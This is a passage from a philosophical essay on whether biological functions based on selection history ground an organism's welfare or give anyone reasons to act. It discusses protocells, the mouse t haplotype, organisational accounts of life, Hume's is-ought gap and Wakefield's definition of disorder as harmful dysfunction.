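Nguyen wants an example that nobody can dismiss as science fiction, so he takes one from research on protocells, simple living cells that chemists hope to build from lifeless molecules. Steen Rasmussen's group counts a chemical system as alive if it combines three roles: a program that stores and uses information, a metabolism that takes in resources, and a container that holds the system together. By 2016 the group had built systems that performed the last two roles and much of the first, but their DNA did not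 yet copy itself. Nguyen calls the first system to perform all three "Eve". Eve's "metabolizer" is the part that turns resources into growth and repair, and Eve would die without it. He thinks turning resources into growth and repair is plainly the metabolizer's function, although Eve has no ancestors.

The obvious reply is that Eve's makers intended the metabolizer to do this, so it has a function as the hands of a watch do. Nguyen therefore introduces Alice, who has built hundreds of protocells. After a blow to the head, Alice mistakes the metabolizer for the part that stores information, and vice versa. She can still assemble the molecules correctly, and she makes Steve, an exact physical duplicate of Eve. Steve's metabolizer keeps him alive, though Alice meant it to store information. Nguyen concludes that it has a biological function no one intended. Since Eve is a physical duplicate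 of Steve, her metabolizer must have the same biological function, in addition to the one her makers gave it.

The step from Steve to Eve depends on the assumption that having a part with a biological function is an intrinsic property, one that physical duplicates always share. A selected-effects theorist denies this, because physical duplicates can have different histories. Nguyen says it would beg the question to reject his cases merely because they conflict with the theory. That is fair, but assuming that functions are intrinsic begs the question against the theory just as much.

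Steve also has more of a history than Nguyen allows. Alice assembles him by a recipe that she has followed hundreds of times, presumably because it produced living cells, and it did so partly because their metabolizers metabolised. Steve's metabolizer is therefore arguably a copy of earlier ones and exists because of what they did, which is all that Millikan requires. Alice's beliefs about it make no difference. To rule this out, Steve would have to be the first protocell ever made, put together by someone who was neither following a successful recipe nor trying to make a metabolizer. That is possible, but such a Steve would be much like Swampman, and we could no longer be sure that the case will actually occur.

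A selected-effects theorist can doubt that the metabolizer has a function and still agree that metabolism is good for Steve. If a bacterium can be better or worse off, it is hard to see why Steve could not be. So even if the case does not refute the definition, it gives some reason to think that things can be good or bad for a living thing with no history of selection.

### Nguyen's argument from the concept of function

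Nguyen also argues directly that biological functions are evaluative. His main premise, the Teleological Conditional, is that a part of a living thing has the function of doing F *only if* doing F is good in itself for that living thing. He infers that all biological functions are evaluative properties. Since biology is full of facts about functions, he concludes that it is full of evaluative facts, and that science does not deal only in value-free facts. Like Bedau, he thinks naturalists should count some values as part of nature, and he doesn't conclude that biology needs anything supernatural.

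Nguyen supports the premise by pointing out that nobody says a weak immune system has the function of letting infections through. The premise also seems to explain why thumping is not a function of the heart, since thumping in itself does a person neither good nor harm. He considers the objection that a man under hopeless torture might be better off dead, though his heart still has the function of pumping. He replies that staying alive is good for the man in one respect, even if it is bad for him on the whole. He says the same about species that breed once and die. Their adrenal glands produce lethal amounts of stress hormones during mating, but the hormones seem to help them breed, and he counts that as good for the animal.

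A worker honeybee is a harder case. Her barbed sting catches in a mammal's skin and tears out of her body when she pulls away. She dies, while the sting keeps pumping venom. Selection seems to have favoured this because it protects the hive, but the worker herself gains nothing from it, and she normally has no offspring that could gain. Nguyen could say that the colony is the living thing that counts, or that protecting her relatives is in the bee's interests. Neither answer is silly, but each stretches the idea of what is good for a living thing until it matches what selection favoured, so that we end up using selection to identify the good.

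The words "in and of itself" cause another difficulty. Nguyen says that if his heart could pump just as well without thumping, he would not care whether it thumped. By the same reasoning, if oxygen could reach his tissues just as well without pumping, he would have no reason to care whether his heart pumped. Pumping is good for what it brings about. If being good in that way satisfies the premise, then a heart sound that leads to a timely diagnosis satisfies it too, and the premise no longer explains why thumping isn't a function.

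Even if the premise is true, it does not show that functions are evaluative. A woman is a widow only if her husband has died. Even if death is always bad for the person who dies, "widow" describes her marital history and does not evaluate anything. Similarly, functions might always go with benefits without consisting in them. Selected-effects theorists can explain why the two usually go together in animals, since effects that spread by selection mostly did so by keeping animals alive and able to breed. Nguyen would reply that pumping is the heart's function at least partly *because* it is good for us. He finds this commonsensical, and many readers will too, but it is a stronger claim than the Teleological Conditional, and he defends it mainly by appeal to intuition.

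He recognises that his opponents may want to replace the ordinary concept with a value-free one rather than analyse it. He asks them to say so openly and warns that many everyday beliefs about functions would then turn out false. Millikan did say openly that she was not analysing the ordinary concept, and she can dispute how many of these beliefs would be false. But because she left value out of her definition, she cannot appeal to it when she turns from crystals to hearts.

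Whoever is right in this dispute, a history of selection does not by itself make it good that a thing performs its function. If Millikan's definition is correct as it stands, the brittle crystals have proper functions in a world where nothing is good for anything. If Nguyen is right, Steve's metabolizer has a function, and performing it is good for Steve, whether or not selection had any part in it. Selection might still contribute to the good of living things, since the crystals are not alive and so do not rule this out. But anyone who believes this needs to explain what a bacterium's ancestry adds to its good that a first protocell, with much the same needs but no ancestors, would lack.

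## Whether performing a function is good for the thing that has it

Sunlight is good for a sugar maple, and acid rain is bad for it. Most people would agree, even after learning that nobody owned the tree or knew it was there. A maple presumably has no feelings or desires, so something else about it must make these statements true. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 that it is the tree's history of selection. If they are right, a mindless organism that came together by pure chance would have no good of its own.

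### From selection to ends, and from ends to welfare

Basl and Sandler distinguish taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. A newborn baby takes no interest in vitamin D, but getting enough of it is in her interest. In the same way, they think, sunlight can be in the interest of a maple that is not aware of it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The maple has its parts and processes because of what such parts and processes did in its ancestors.
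2. If a thing's parts and processes have a history of selection, the thing has ends.
3. If a thing has ends, it has a good of its own, and the ends determine what that good consists in.
4. So the maple has a good of its own.

The step from selection to ends relies on cases like nectar. Flowers make nectar because it attracted pollinators to earlier flowers, so it seems fair to say that they make it *in order to* attract pollinators, regardless of anyone's wishes. The argument depends mostly on the next step, from having ends to having a good of one's own, which Basl and Sandler call the Sufficiency Thesis. They hold that being good or bad for a thing with ends consists in helping or hindering it in achieving them. Anyone who accepts this and grants that Bedau's brittle crystals have ends would have to say that cleaving is good for the crystals.

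Biocentrists hold that all living things matter morally. McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, describes how they looked for a theory on which plants have interests and cars do not. Gary Varner, for example, counted only functions that come from natural selection. Basl and Sandler see no good reason for this limit. People put wheels on cars because of what wheels do, so cars also have parts with a history of selection, and by the same argument they have a good of their own.

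Basl and Sandler accept this conclusion after looking for a way to avoid it. To the suggestion that only living things have a good of their own, they reply by asking why life should matter, if not because living things have ends. Another objection is that a tool's ends are really those of its makers. They answer with a child whose parents use genes and upbringing to make her want to be a musician. The parents' plans explain her ambition, but the ambition is still hers. Being made for someone's use doesn't rule out having a good of one's own either, since people bred sheepdogs for use, and breaking a sheepdog's leg is bad for the dog.

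These replies show that having a maker with a purpose doesn't take away a good that a thing would otherwise have, but not that having a purpose gives a thing a good. The child and the sheepdog have desires and feelings, so they would have a good of their own whatever they were made for. McShane describes a car with a button that makes it explode once the driver has got clear. The designer chose the button for this effect, but it is hard to see how exploding benefits the car. Basl and Sandler might answer that the car as a whole is for transport, and that the button defeats this larger end. That answer wouldn't work for a firework, which has no larger end. The Sufficiency Thesis implies that a dry night and a lit match are good for a firework and rain is bad for it, but hardly anyone would think the firework better off for having burned up.

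### Why Basl speaks of ends and not functions

Basl developed the argument in a 2019 book. Its third chapter, *The Etiological Account of Teleological Welfare*, replies to subjectivists, who think that a being's welfare depends on its own mental states. Basl sets three conditions that the good of a mindless organism must meet. It must be *non-arbitrary*, so that there is a reason to count sunlight and not darkness as good for a maple. It must be *non-derivative*, meaning that it doesn't come from someone else's interests, whereas oil seems to be good for a tractor only because a farmer wants to plough. And it must be *subject-relative*, or good for the maple itself. Basl claims that if selection really gives organisms ends, those ends meet these conditions.

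It is easy to see how a maple's ends could be non-arbitrary and non-derivative, since nobody chose them, but the demand for subject-relativity is harder to meet. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, and Basl counts deliberate selection as a source of ends, so having a flat face is one of a pug's ends. It is the pug's own end in the same sense that the musician's ambition is her own, but a flat face makes it hard for the pug to breathe. A history of selection can therefore show which animal has an end without showing that achieving it makes the animal better off.

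The chapter also argues that a theory of welfare based on ends is better than one based on functions. One advantage is that Basl doesn't have to decide which theory of functions is correct. Some functions have nothing to do with welfare. McShane points out that on Cummins's definition, the tissue that carries water up a tree has the function of making woodworkers rich, relative to an analysis of how an economy makes profits. Ends also belong to the whole organism more naturally than functions do. Light and water are good for a plant because they help it achieve what its parts are for, even though neither is a function of any of those parts.

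This difference matters for one of McShane's main objections. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, where its ancestors kept cool by releasing a lot of water through their stomata, the pores in their leaves. The climate then turns cool and dry. The stomata keep releasing water, as they were selected to do, and the plant may die of drought. A theory that equated a plant's good with the performance of its functions would imply that the stomata are doing the plant good. McShane calls this idea of welfare deeply conservative because it assumes that what worked for a plant's ancestors is best for the plant now.

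Basl answers that a plant's ends are nested. The stomata release water quickly in order to release it at a rate that suits the surroundings, and they do that in order to help the plant survive and reproduce. All three ends correctly describe what selection favoured. In the dry climate, the narrowest end conflicts with the wider ones, and if the wider ones take priority, the plant is doing badly. McShane notes that Basl leaves open how to rank a plant's ends. But selection favoured rapid water loss only because it helped plants survive and reproduce, which suggests that the wider ends take priority.

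She also objects that, on this view, nothing unprecedented could be good for a plant. Suppose a mutation causes one plant in the dry climate to close its stomata at midday, which saves its life. The new trait has no history of selection, so it has no selected function. This seems a good objection to defining welfare by functions but a poor one to Basl's theory, because survival was already one of the plant's ends, and a new trait can promote it just as watering does.

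The ranking causes trouble elsewhere, though. If rapid water loss counts only because it served survival, then by the same reasoning survival counts only because it served reproduction. McShane describes a plant that responds to drought by putting all its energy into seeds, and dies as a result. The plant seems to do worse and its offspring better. But if the plant's good is determined by its widest end, reproduction, it has done as well as it could. Some philosophers, including John Nolt and Sune Holm, therefore leave reproduction out of welfare. That may be sensible, but nothing in the history of selection supports it, so they must be relying on some other idea of what is good for a plant.

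### What selection favours

William FitzPatrick has made the general form of this objection since 2000, and he restates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. A trait spreads when the gene variants that tend to produce it leave more copies of themselves than rival variants do. Such traits often keep an organism healthy, but its health affects whether they spread only by affecting the number of copies. So if selection determines an organism's ends, its ultimate end is, roughly, to pass on its genes at least as well as its rivals do rather than to flourish, although the two often go together. FitzPatrick adds that if a benevolent designer had made living things for their own good, their functions would have served their welfare.

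Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, discusses one of FitzPatrick's examples. Male elephant seals fight each other for exclusive access to females, and some are injured or die. The fighting does what selection favoured, but it is bad for the seals it kills. Moosavi points out that FitzPatrick is using the ordinary idea of welfare, whereas the philosophers he was criticising, who base ethics on natural goodness, take flourishing to be living the life characteristic of one's kind. For a male elephant seal, that life includes fights. This is a fair reply on their behalf, but it doesn't help Basl, because these philosophers don't derive flourishing from selection. The reply also brings flourishing close to being good of one's kind, and a seal can live a typical life for its kind while being badly off.

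### Genes that spread at a mouse's expense

The winner of an elephant seal fight at least gets to breed, so someone who thinks breeding is good for an animal can say that fighting was good for him. The t haplotype of the house mouse is a better test. It is a group of genes on one chromosome, and mice almost always inherit them together. Like the fruit fly gene that Buller describes, it increases its own share of a male's offspring by damaging sperm.

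A male with one copy of the complex produces equal numbers of sperm with it and without it. Several of its genes make products that interfere with the movement of sperm tails. Another gene partly restores this movement, but only in the sperm that carry it, so the others swim badly. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that he passes the complex to 90 to 100 per cent of his young, instead of the half expected under ordinary inheritance. Females pass it to the usual half (*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*).

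The complex does not spread to every mouse because it also carries harmful mutations. A mouse with two copies dies or is sterile, depending on the variant. According to Presgraves and colleagues, zero to about 30 per cent of mice carry the complex, depending on the population.

Suppose two carriers of a lethal variant mate. The mother passes it to half of the embryos and the father to at least 90 per cent, so 45 to 50 per cent of the embryos receive two copies and die, compared with 25 per cent if the father's sperm had competed equally. A litter that would have had seven pups should therefore have about 3.5 to 3.9. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a result close to this: deaths before birth reduced the average litter from such matings from seven pups to four.

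Selection favoured the complex because it disables rival sperm, not because it kills embryos. The complex rarely exchanges genes with the ordinary version of the chromosome, and the harmful mutations that kill embryos have built up in it as a side effect. Disabling the rival sperm does not benefit the male who produced them. If his mate has no other partner, it may not harm him much either, since the mouse researchers found no further loss of fertility in such pairs, although earlier studies had found carrier males less fertile. The harm is clearer when females mate with several males. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, note that males carrying genes of this sort often do worse when their sperm compete with another male's.

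Basl could follow Griffiths, who relates the functions of such genes to the genes themselves, and treat spreading as an end of the complex alone. But then the complex seems to meet the conditions of the argument he makes with Sandler, since it has parts that are there because of what earlier copies of them did. A stretch of chromosome would then have a good of its own, and damaging a mouse's sperm would promote that good.

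By the same reasoning, a dog's heart would have a good of its own, because its valves and muscle also have histories of selection. Basl could insist that only whole organisms count, but he has already accepted that cars have a good of their own, so he would need a new reason to exclude hearts and chromosomes. McShane mentions that she and Basl have both criticised earlier biocentrists over this sort of difficulty, which philosophers call the units of selection problem.

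### A tree without ancestors

Basl and Sandler recognise that their theory makes welfare depend on ancestry. If a duplicate of an ordinary flower came into existence by chance, as Swampman did, it would make nectar and wilt without water just as the ordinary flower does. They hold that drought would harm the ordinary flower but not the duplicate. This is hard to accept, since the two flowers need the same things and die in the same way without them.

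Holm raised a related objection to Varner's theory in 2012. He imagined an artificial organism called Arto, which people have designed to sustain itself and reproduce. Varner would have to deny that Arto has any interests, because natural selection did not produce it. Basl replies in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that Arto's designers selected its parts, so Arto has ends and interests. This answers the objection for Arto, but not for organisms that nobody designed.

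If the interests of a mindless organism come from selection, then one formed by chance has none. Basl accepts this consequence and tries to make it less surprising. He points out that torturing a dog formed by chance would still be bad for it, because it would have a mind. It would lack only the interests that come from selection. He then imagines throwing gears over his shoulder while searching through a box, so that they happen to land as an exact duplicate of a clock. This object is not for telling the time, and nobody frustrates its ends by failing to wind it. If we accept this about the clock, he thinks, we should accept that a chance-made organism has no ends either.

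The clock example does support the claim that a thing without a history has no purposes. But few people think it is bad for an *ordinary* clock when nobody winds it, so we can't use the example to determine whether having no purposes means having no welfare. We say that drought harms a flower because the flower wilts and dies, and the duplicate wilts and dies too.

Basl and Sandler defend their view mainly by arguing that it has no alternative. McShane quotes their warning that without selection we are left with "nothing but speculation and arbitrary claims" about what is good for mindless things. In a later chapter, Basl likewise calls his theory the only option for biocentrists. This defence fails if another theory can explain why drought is bad for both flowers.

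### Systems that keep themselves going

Christensen and Bickhard offer such a theory in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*. They begin by contrasting a rock with a living cell. Once magma has cooled into a rock, the rock holds together without anything more happening, and if it splits, there are two smaller rocks. A cell holds together only as long as it takes in energy and uses it to maintain and repair itself. If these processes stop, it breaks down into its chemical constituents. Christensen and Bickhard call a system "autonomous" if it helps to create the conditions it needs to exist. In their view, whatever contributes to this is useful to the system, and this usefulness is the basic biological norm.

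On this account, heart failure is bad for a dog because of what it does to the dog now. The heart moves the blood that supplies the dog's cells, and those cells power the heart itself and the muscles the dog uses to breathe and eat. When the heart stops, everything that depends on it stops too. The account also explains why some failures are worse than others. On the selected-effects theory, a stopped heart and slightly short-sighted eyes both fail to perform their functions, but the theory gives no way to tell which failure matters more to the animal. Christensen and Bickhard point out that a short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens carefully and watches the rest of its group, whereas no such adjustment can make up for a stopped heart.

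The account also applies to benefits that selection may have had nothing to do with. A person's calf muscles help move blood through the legs when she walks, which is why sitting still on a long flight can lead to blood clots. It may be unclear whether selection favoured calf muscles for this effect, but the effect is clearly useful to her.

Most of the cases that troubled Basl's theory become easier to explain. Drought is bad for both flowers because both need water to stay alive. Rapid water loss is bad for the plant in the dry climate, whatever it did for the plant's ancestors. Disabling half of a male mouse's sperm does not help keep him alive, so it does not count as a benefit to him.

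Christensen and Bickhard go further and accuse the selected-effects theory of inconsistency. They argue that selection can favour a mutation only if it is already useful, so selection cannot be the original source of norms. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) similarly describe selection as a passive filter that can preserve only what organisms have already achieved by their own work. They also object that selected-effects theories treat benefit to the organism as irrelevant. But selection doesn't always require benefit to the organism. The mouse complex spreads without benefiting the mouse, and Bedau's crystals spread without benefiting anything. A selected-effects theorist can also reply that a theory of functions need not be a theory of benefit. The criticism is more damaging to Basl, who wants to derive welfare from selection.

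Reproduction is still a difficult case for Christensen and Bickhard's account. Spawning does not help salmon survive if they die afterward, so the account implies that spawning is not good for them. Many people will find this more plausible than the opposite. However, Christensen and Bickhard also count a species as autonomous, because reproduction keeps it in existence, and they count cities as autonomous too. Spawning would then be useful to the species even though it kills the salmon. Anyone who turns their account into a theory of welfare has to decide whether species and cities can be better or worse off.

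### Flames and hurricanes

Holm bases interests on a thing's ability to help maintain the conditions it needs to exist. A candle flame has this ability because it melts wax, which rises up the wick and feeds the flame, while the hot air above it draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane has it too, because its winds increase evaporation from a warm sea, and when the water vapour condenses it releases heat that drives the winds. McShane reports that Holm admits flames and hurricanes would have interests on his theory, which implies that blowing out a candle is bad for the flame.

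Basl regards this as a reason to prefer his own theory, since a natural hurricane is a standard example of something with no function or purpose. His objection would be stronger if he did not think that rust is bad for cars. Holm can also say that some surprising consequences are acceptable if a theory explains the ordinary cases well. But this one is serious, because a hurricane seems no more able to benefit from anything than the vortex in Bedau's draining bath.

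A stricter definition might exclude the flame. Christensen and Bickhard contrast a cell with the howl of a loudspeaker that is too close to its microphone. The howl helps to sustain itself, but it depends almost entirely on the amplifier. A cell has machinery for converting energy and responding flexibly to disturbances, and a flame has nothing comparable. Matteo Mossio and his colleagues require "closure". Roughly, a system has closure when its parts depend on each other and together maintain the whole, so that the system partly determines its own existence. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who described an organism as a being whose parts produce one another. A flame has hardly any distinct parts, so it probably lacks closure. But McShane reports that Mossio and Leonardo Bich concede that closure may not exclude every non-living thing.

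Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, calls the difficulty of including the right things the problem of scope. Even a perfect solution would not explain why a thing that maintains itself can be harmed, while a thing that others maintain can only be damaged. McShane thinks supporters of this approach have not explained this difference. She observes that we don't think people who depend on others for money are harder to harm financially, and that we usually think those who need the most help have especially strong interests.

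Her comparison is not quite fair, because a newborn baby who depends on her parents for everything still breathes, digests her food and heals, so she maintains herself in Christensen and Bickhard's sense. But their account doesn't explain why ceasing to exist is bad *for the cell*. They derive the norm from the physical difference between a system that keeps its energy flowing and one that has run down. This difference is real, but we can only use it to determine when a cell has ceased to exist. A rock also ceases to exist when waves grind it into sand, and nobody thinks this is bad for the rock.

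### Whether welfare needs a subject

Some philosophers conclude that nothing can be bad for a cell or a maple, because only a being with experiences or desires can be better or worse off. Peter Singer, for example, holds that a thing without sentience has no interests. McShane, who doesn't endorse this view, suggests how its supporters could explain why so many people believe otherwise. They could say that we readily see purposes in things that have none, and that because plants feed, grow, repair damage and resist disease, much as we do, it is easy to imagine that they are trying to.

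The philosopher Wayne Sumner gave a more direct argument in 1996. Welfare, he says, is a matter of how well a life is going *for* the one whose life it is. We can explain what this means for a being that likes some things and dislikes others, because it has a point of view from which its life can go well or badly. A theory that leaves out the being's attitudes needs another explanation, and Sumner thinks nobody has found one. In his view, theories based on biological functions measure how good a specimen an organism is, not its welfare. Dutch elm disease makes an elm a worse elm, but Sumner would deny that it makes the elm worse off.

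He does not claim to have ruled out other explanations. Christensen and Bickhard could say that water is good *for* a particular elm because it helps keep that elm in existence. But a coat of paint also helps keep a particular car in existence, so they would have to explain why it matters that the elm, unlike the car, helps maintain itself.

An obvious objection to Sumner's view is that things can be good for us whether or not we want them. A baby doesn't want a vaccination, and a dog may hate its medicine. Supporters can reply that the vaccination prevents later suffering and lets the baby live to want and enjoy other things. A man in a permanent coma is a harder case. If he will never have another experience or desire, his heartbeat does him no good on Sumner's view, unless it fulfils a wish he had earlier. On an organisational account, it still does him good because it keeps his body going.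 People disagree about such cases, and neither answer is obvious.

The maple is no easier a case. We can deny that it has a welfare and still say that sunlight helps it grow and acid rain damages it, which may be all most people mean when they call sunlight good for the tree and acid rain bad for it. Someone who is sure that the damage is also bad for the tree has a reason to look for a better theory of welfare than Sumner's. An organisational account seems more promising than one based on selection, since it applies equally to a tree with no ancestors.

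On either of these views, a dog's heartbeat is good for the dog because of what it does now. It keeps the dog's body working and lets the dog go on eating, playing and sleeping in the sun. Selection explains why dogs have hearts, and probably why they enjoy these things, but a dog that came into existence by chance would need its heart just as much. The heart has no experiences or desires, so if Sumner is right, none of this is good for the heart itself.

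## Whether a function gives anyone a reason to act

A vet has several reasons to treat a dog with a failing heart. The dog is breathless and frightened, its owner loves it, and treating sick animals is her job. If functions are reason-giving norms, she also has a reason to treat it because its heart is supposed to pump and isn't pumping properly. She would have this reason even if none of the others applied. Two classic arguments in moral philosophy cast doubt on this extra reason.

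### Hume's gap and Moore's question

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality reason for a while about what *is* the case and then suddenly switch to what *ought* to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation of how an "ought" could follow from premises that don't contain one. His complaint applies directly to this argument:

1. Selection favoured hearts for pumping.
2. So this heart ought to pump.

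The premise that selection favoured hearts for pumping is about the past, not about what ought to happen. A selected-effects theorist can make the argument valid by defining "ought to pump" as "belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping", but the conclusion is then only about the history of hearts. If "ought" means more than that, the argument needs another premise, such as "things ought to do whatever selection favoured them for", and that premise needs a defence.

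Casebeer (2001), in *Natural Ethical Facts*, discusses John Searle's 1964 attempt to manage without an extra premise. Searle started from the fact that Jones had uttered the words of a promise to pay Smith five dollars, and concluded in a few steps that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that Searle was relying on the rules of promising, and that we can ask whether we ought to have such rules. Casebeer suggests that evolution may be different, because nobody chooses to take part in it. But someone born into a family feud didn't choose to take part either, and can still ask whether they have any reason to take revenge. Similarly, a woman on the contraceptive pill may know what ovaries are for, and she doesn't seem to be overlooking a reason to ovulate.

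G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) attacks definitions rather than inferences. Moore argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as silly as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. But we can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, and he thought the same would be true of any other natural property. It certainly seems true of selected functions, since someone who knows that selection favoured hearts for pumping can still ask whether this heart ought to pump.

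The usual reply is that an open question shows only that two expressions differ in meaning. They can still stand for the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Casebeer reports that Moore himself, in a preface he never published, admitted confusing the claim that goodness cannot be analysed in a particular way with the claim that it cannot be analysed at all.

### Rules with and without reasons

How much Moore's question matters depends on what sort of "ought" it contains. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished two senses in which a claim can be normative. It can merely state what some rule requires or allows, or it can imply that somebody has a reason.

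Etiquette provides clear examples of the first sense. It requires a person invited in the third person ("Mrs Smith requests the pleasure of your company") to answer in the third person. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that this rule applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense. By the standards of etiquette, he should reply in the third person, but he may have no reason to. If a casual reply would hurt Mrs Smith, he does have a reason, but it comes from her feelings and not from the rule alone.

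Like a rule of etiquette, the norm set by a selected function applies whatever anyone thinks of it. But rules of etiquette apply to people, who can decide whether to follow them, while "This heart ought to pump" applies to a heart, which can't have a reason to do anything. Anyone who thinks the heart's function gives a vet a reason to act therefore has to explain how a standard for the heart can require anything of her.

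Rebus Community's *Evolutionary Ethics* illustrates how moral claims differ from claims about rules with the example of Mitt, who stole some money. It would be strange to say that he did something morally wrong but that we should do nothing about it. A pest controller, however, can sensibly say that a rat's heart is supposed to pump but that we should do nothing to keep it going. As with the liver fluke, any slight reason to help the rat seems to come from its life or its suffering, not from the function. The traits that help a tumour to spread have proper functions too, but an oncologist who blocks them doesn't seem to be overriding even a slight reason to let them work.

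### Post's equation

In *From Is to Ought*, Post tries to cross Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" without deducing one from the other. He proposes that an adaptation is *for* something if and only if that is its selected effect, as camouflage is the selected effect of the peppered moth's dark wings. He treats "is for", "is supposed to" and "ought to", in a suitably weak sense, as interchangeable. If his proposal is correct, one kind of "ought" is an objective part of nature.

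Post models his theory on the discovery that the temperature of a liquid is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. You can't deduce that your coffee is hot just from a description of how its molecules move. Physicists proposed the equation as a hypothesis and accepted it because of how much it explained. Before then, someone could have sensibly asked whether coffee with fast-moving molecules was hot. He concludes that neither Hume's gap nor Moore's question is an obstacle to a theory of this kind.

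Post adds that he isn't claiming a strict identity. Being for camouflage is a property of the dark colour, and being the effect that selection favoured is a property of the camouflage, so they can't be the same property. He compares his claim to the statement that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which connects a fact about a sentence with a fact about snow. This protects him from objections that assume he is identifying two properties. But it makes little difference to Moore's question, since we can also ask whether an equivalence leaves out what was normative.

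Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think that equations of this kind leave out normativity. They borrow J. L. Mackie's idea that a normative property must have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, and argue that the properties natural science describes lack this. Post replies that pumping *is* to be pursued, in the sense that it is what the heart is supposed to do, and that his equation explains this. He accuses them of a double standard, because nobody complains that physics leaves the heat out of temperature.

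Post's reply works if the question is whether the heart is for pumping. A good enough theory could settle that, even if competent speakers found the answer surprising. (Bedau and Nguyen would deny that this theory is good enough, but for other reasons.) But we can also ask whether anyone has a reason to keep the heart pumping, and Post's equation does not address that.

Parfit thought the comparison with heat fails at this point. Before modern physics, people thought of heat roughly as whatever melts solids, boils liquids and causes certain sensations. This left a gap for physicists to fill by discovering what does those things. Parfit argued that our concepts of right and wrong and of reasons leave no such gap for a discovery about causes to fill. Some naturalists would dispute this. But even they need an equation that explains what reasons do, as the kinetic theory explains why hot coffee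 burns. It would have to explain why giving the heart's function no weight would be a mistake. The history of selection explains why there are hearts, and perhaps why some are defective, but not why that would be a mistake.

Post's examples suggest that he is describing norms in Parfit's first sense. Following Allan Gibbard, he takes a norm to be a possible rule that an imperative could express. A newly hatched chick has a mechanism for imprinting on its mother, so the chick ought to imprint on her. Post calls this claim "intrinsically action-guiding" because it entails the rule "Imprint on Mom", although the chick can't represent the rule. Etiquette is action-guiding in this sense too.

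Post finds something closer to morality in guppies. When a large fish approaches a shoal, a few guppies swim out to see whether it is a predator. If enough of them stay together, they can confuse a predator by scattering, so a scout that hangs back puts the others in more danger. Each scout keeps up with its companions the first time, and afterwards does whatever they did the time before. If selection favoured the mechanism behind this behaviour, Post says, the guppies ought to follow this rule. He calls it a primitive moral rule because it restrains self-interest that would harm others and applies to every guppy in the same position.

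Post avoids drawing conclusions about people. He says this kind of normativity has, "in itself, not much" to do with the moral kind. He hopes that a similar method could work for morality, perhaps by equating what we morally ought to do with what would meet human needs or bring the most happiness. So Post would need a second equation to get from a function to a reason, between some natural fact and what people have reason to do. That fact might have nothing to do with selection.

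### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

Doctors usually have a reason to treat a disorder, so medicine is a good place to look for the premise that connects functions with reasons. The most influential proposal is Jerome Wakefield's, which Thornton examines in *Naturalism and dysfunction*. Wakefield defines a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*. A dysfunction is the failure of a bodily or mental mechanism to do what natural selection favoured it for, and he regards this as a matter of fact. Whether the condition is harmful is a value judgement, which he thinks depends on the standards of the person's culture.

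A disorder has to meet both conditions. A woman whose toes never separated fully before birth may have a dysfunction, but if she walks and runs as well as anyone, she has no disorder. A grieving man may feel terrible, but if grief is doing what it evolved to do, he has no disorder either. In *The Loss of Sadness* (2007), Allan Horwitz and Wakefield argue that psychiatrists often mistake this kind of normal sadness for depression.

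Requiring a dysfunction can therefore rule out a diagnosis that a society would like to make. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. Many slave owners may have believed that running away was bad for the runaways. On Wakefield's definition, running away would still not be a disorder, because no mechanism had failed.

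But the reason to treat someone seems to come from the harm. A doctor has a reason to help the grieving man sleep, although nothing in him has malfunctioned, and she has no obvious reason to separate the woman's toes. A dysfunction may affect which treatment will work, or whether an insurer will pay for it. To conclude that a disorder gives anyone a reason to treat it, Wakefield must assume that people, or at least doctors, have reason to relieve harm. Since he lets a culture's standards determine what is harmful, he must also assume that those standards are good enough to give doctors reasons.

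The psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford denies that Wakefield has kept values out of the concept of dysfunction. A dysfunction is a failure of function, and Fulford thinks that calling something a failure already makes a negative value judgement. Thornton answers that a "failure" is just any divergence from the function, so the word need not bring in a value if the function doesn't. A selected-effects theorist can say the same about "malfunction".

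Values could also enter through the choice of which selection to count. Thornton cites a difficulty that Rachel Cooper has raised. If only the original selection counts, then failing at a use that a trait acquired later can't make the trait diseased. If only recent selection counts, then conditions that technology has long compensated for may not be dysfunctions. For example, if glasses let short-sighted people have as many children as anyone else for many generations, sharp distance vision might stop being a function of the eye. If we chose between these versions by asking which gives the list of diseases that doctors want to treat, our values would help determine what a dysfunction is. Wakefield would do better to choose the version that best explains why people have the trait.

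He does use benefits to identify functions. He starts with clear cases in which an organ does some good, and not by accident, as eyes do by seeing. A function is then any effect that explains why its mechanism exists through the same underlying process as in those cases, which turned out to be natural selection. But this doesn't make benefit part of what a function is, just as prospectors may look for gold by its colour even though its atomic structure is what makes it gold.

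Thornton's own objection is that Wittgenstein's puzzle about rules, which Millikan used functions to solve, arises for functions too. The fact that hearts have pumped so far fits both the function of pumping and the function of pumping until 2100 and then stopping. Millikan says we can drop the clause about 2100 because it doesn't help explain why hearts spread. Thornton asks from what point of view her explanation is simpler. He argues that she can't rely on our sense of which meanings are natural, because meaning is what she is trying to explain. He thinks Wakefield faces the same problem, since Wakefield is trying to explain what makes a condition pathological.

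The objection seems weaker in medicine. We can judge that one causal explanation of hearts is simpler than another without any prior idea of disease. That judgment relies on norms of good explanation, but so do physics and chemistry, and those norms don't imply that pumping is valuable or that anyone should treat a heart that has stopped.

### Virtue as natural goodness

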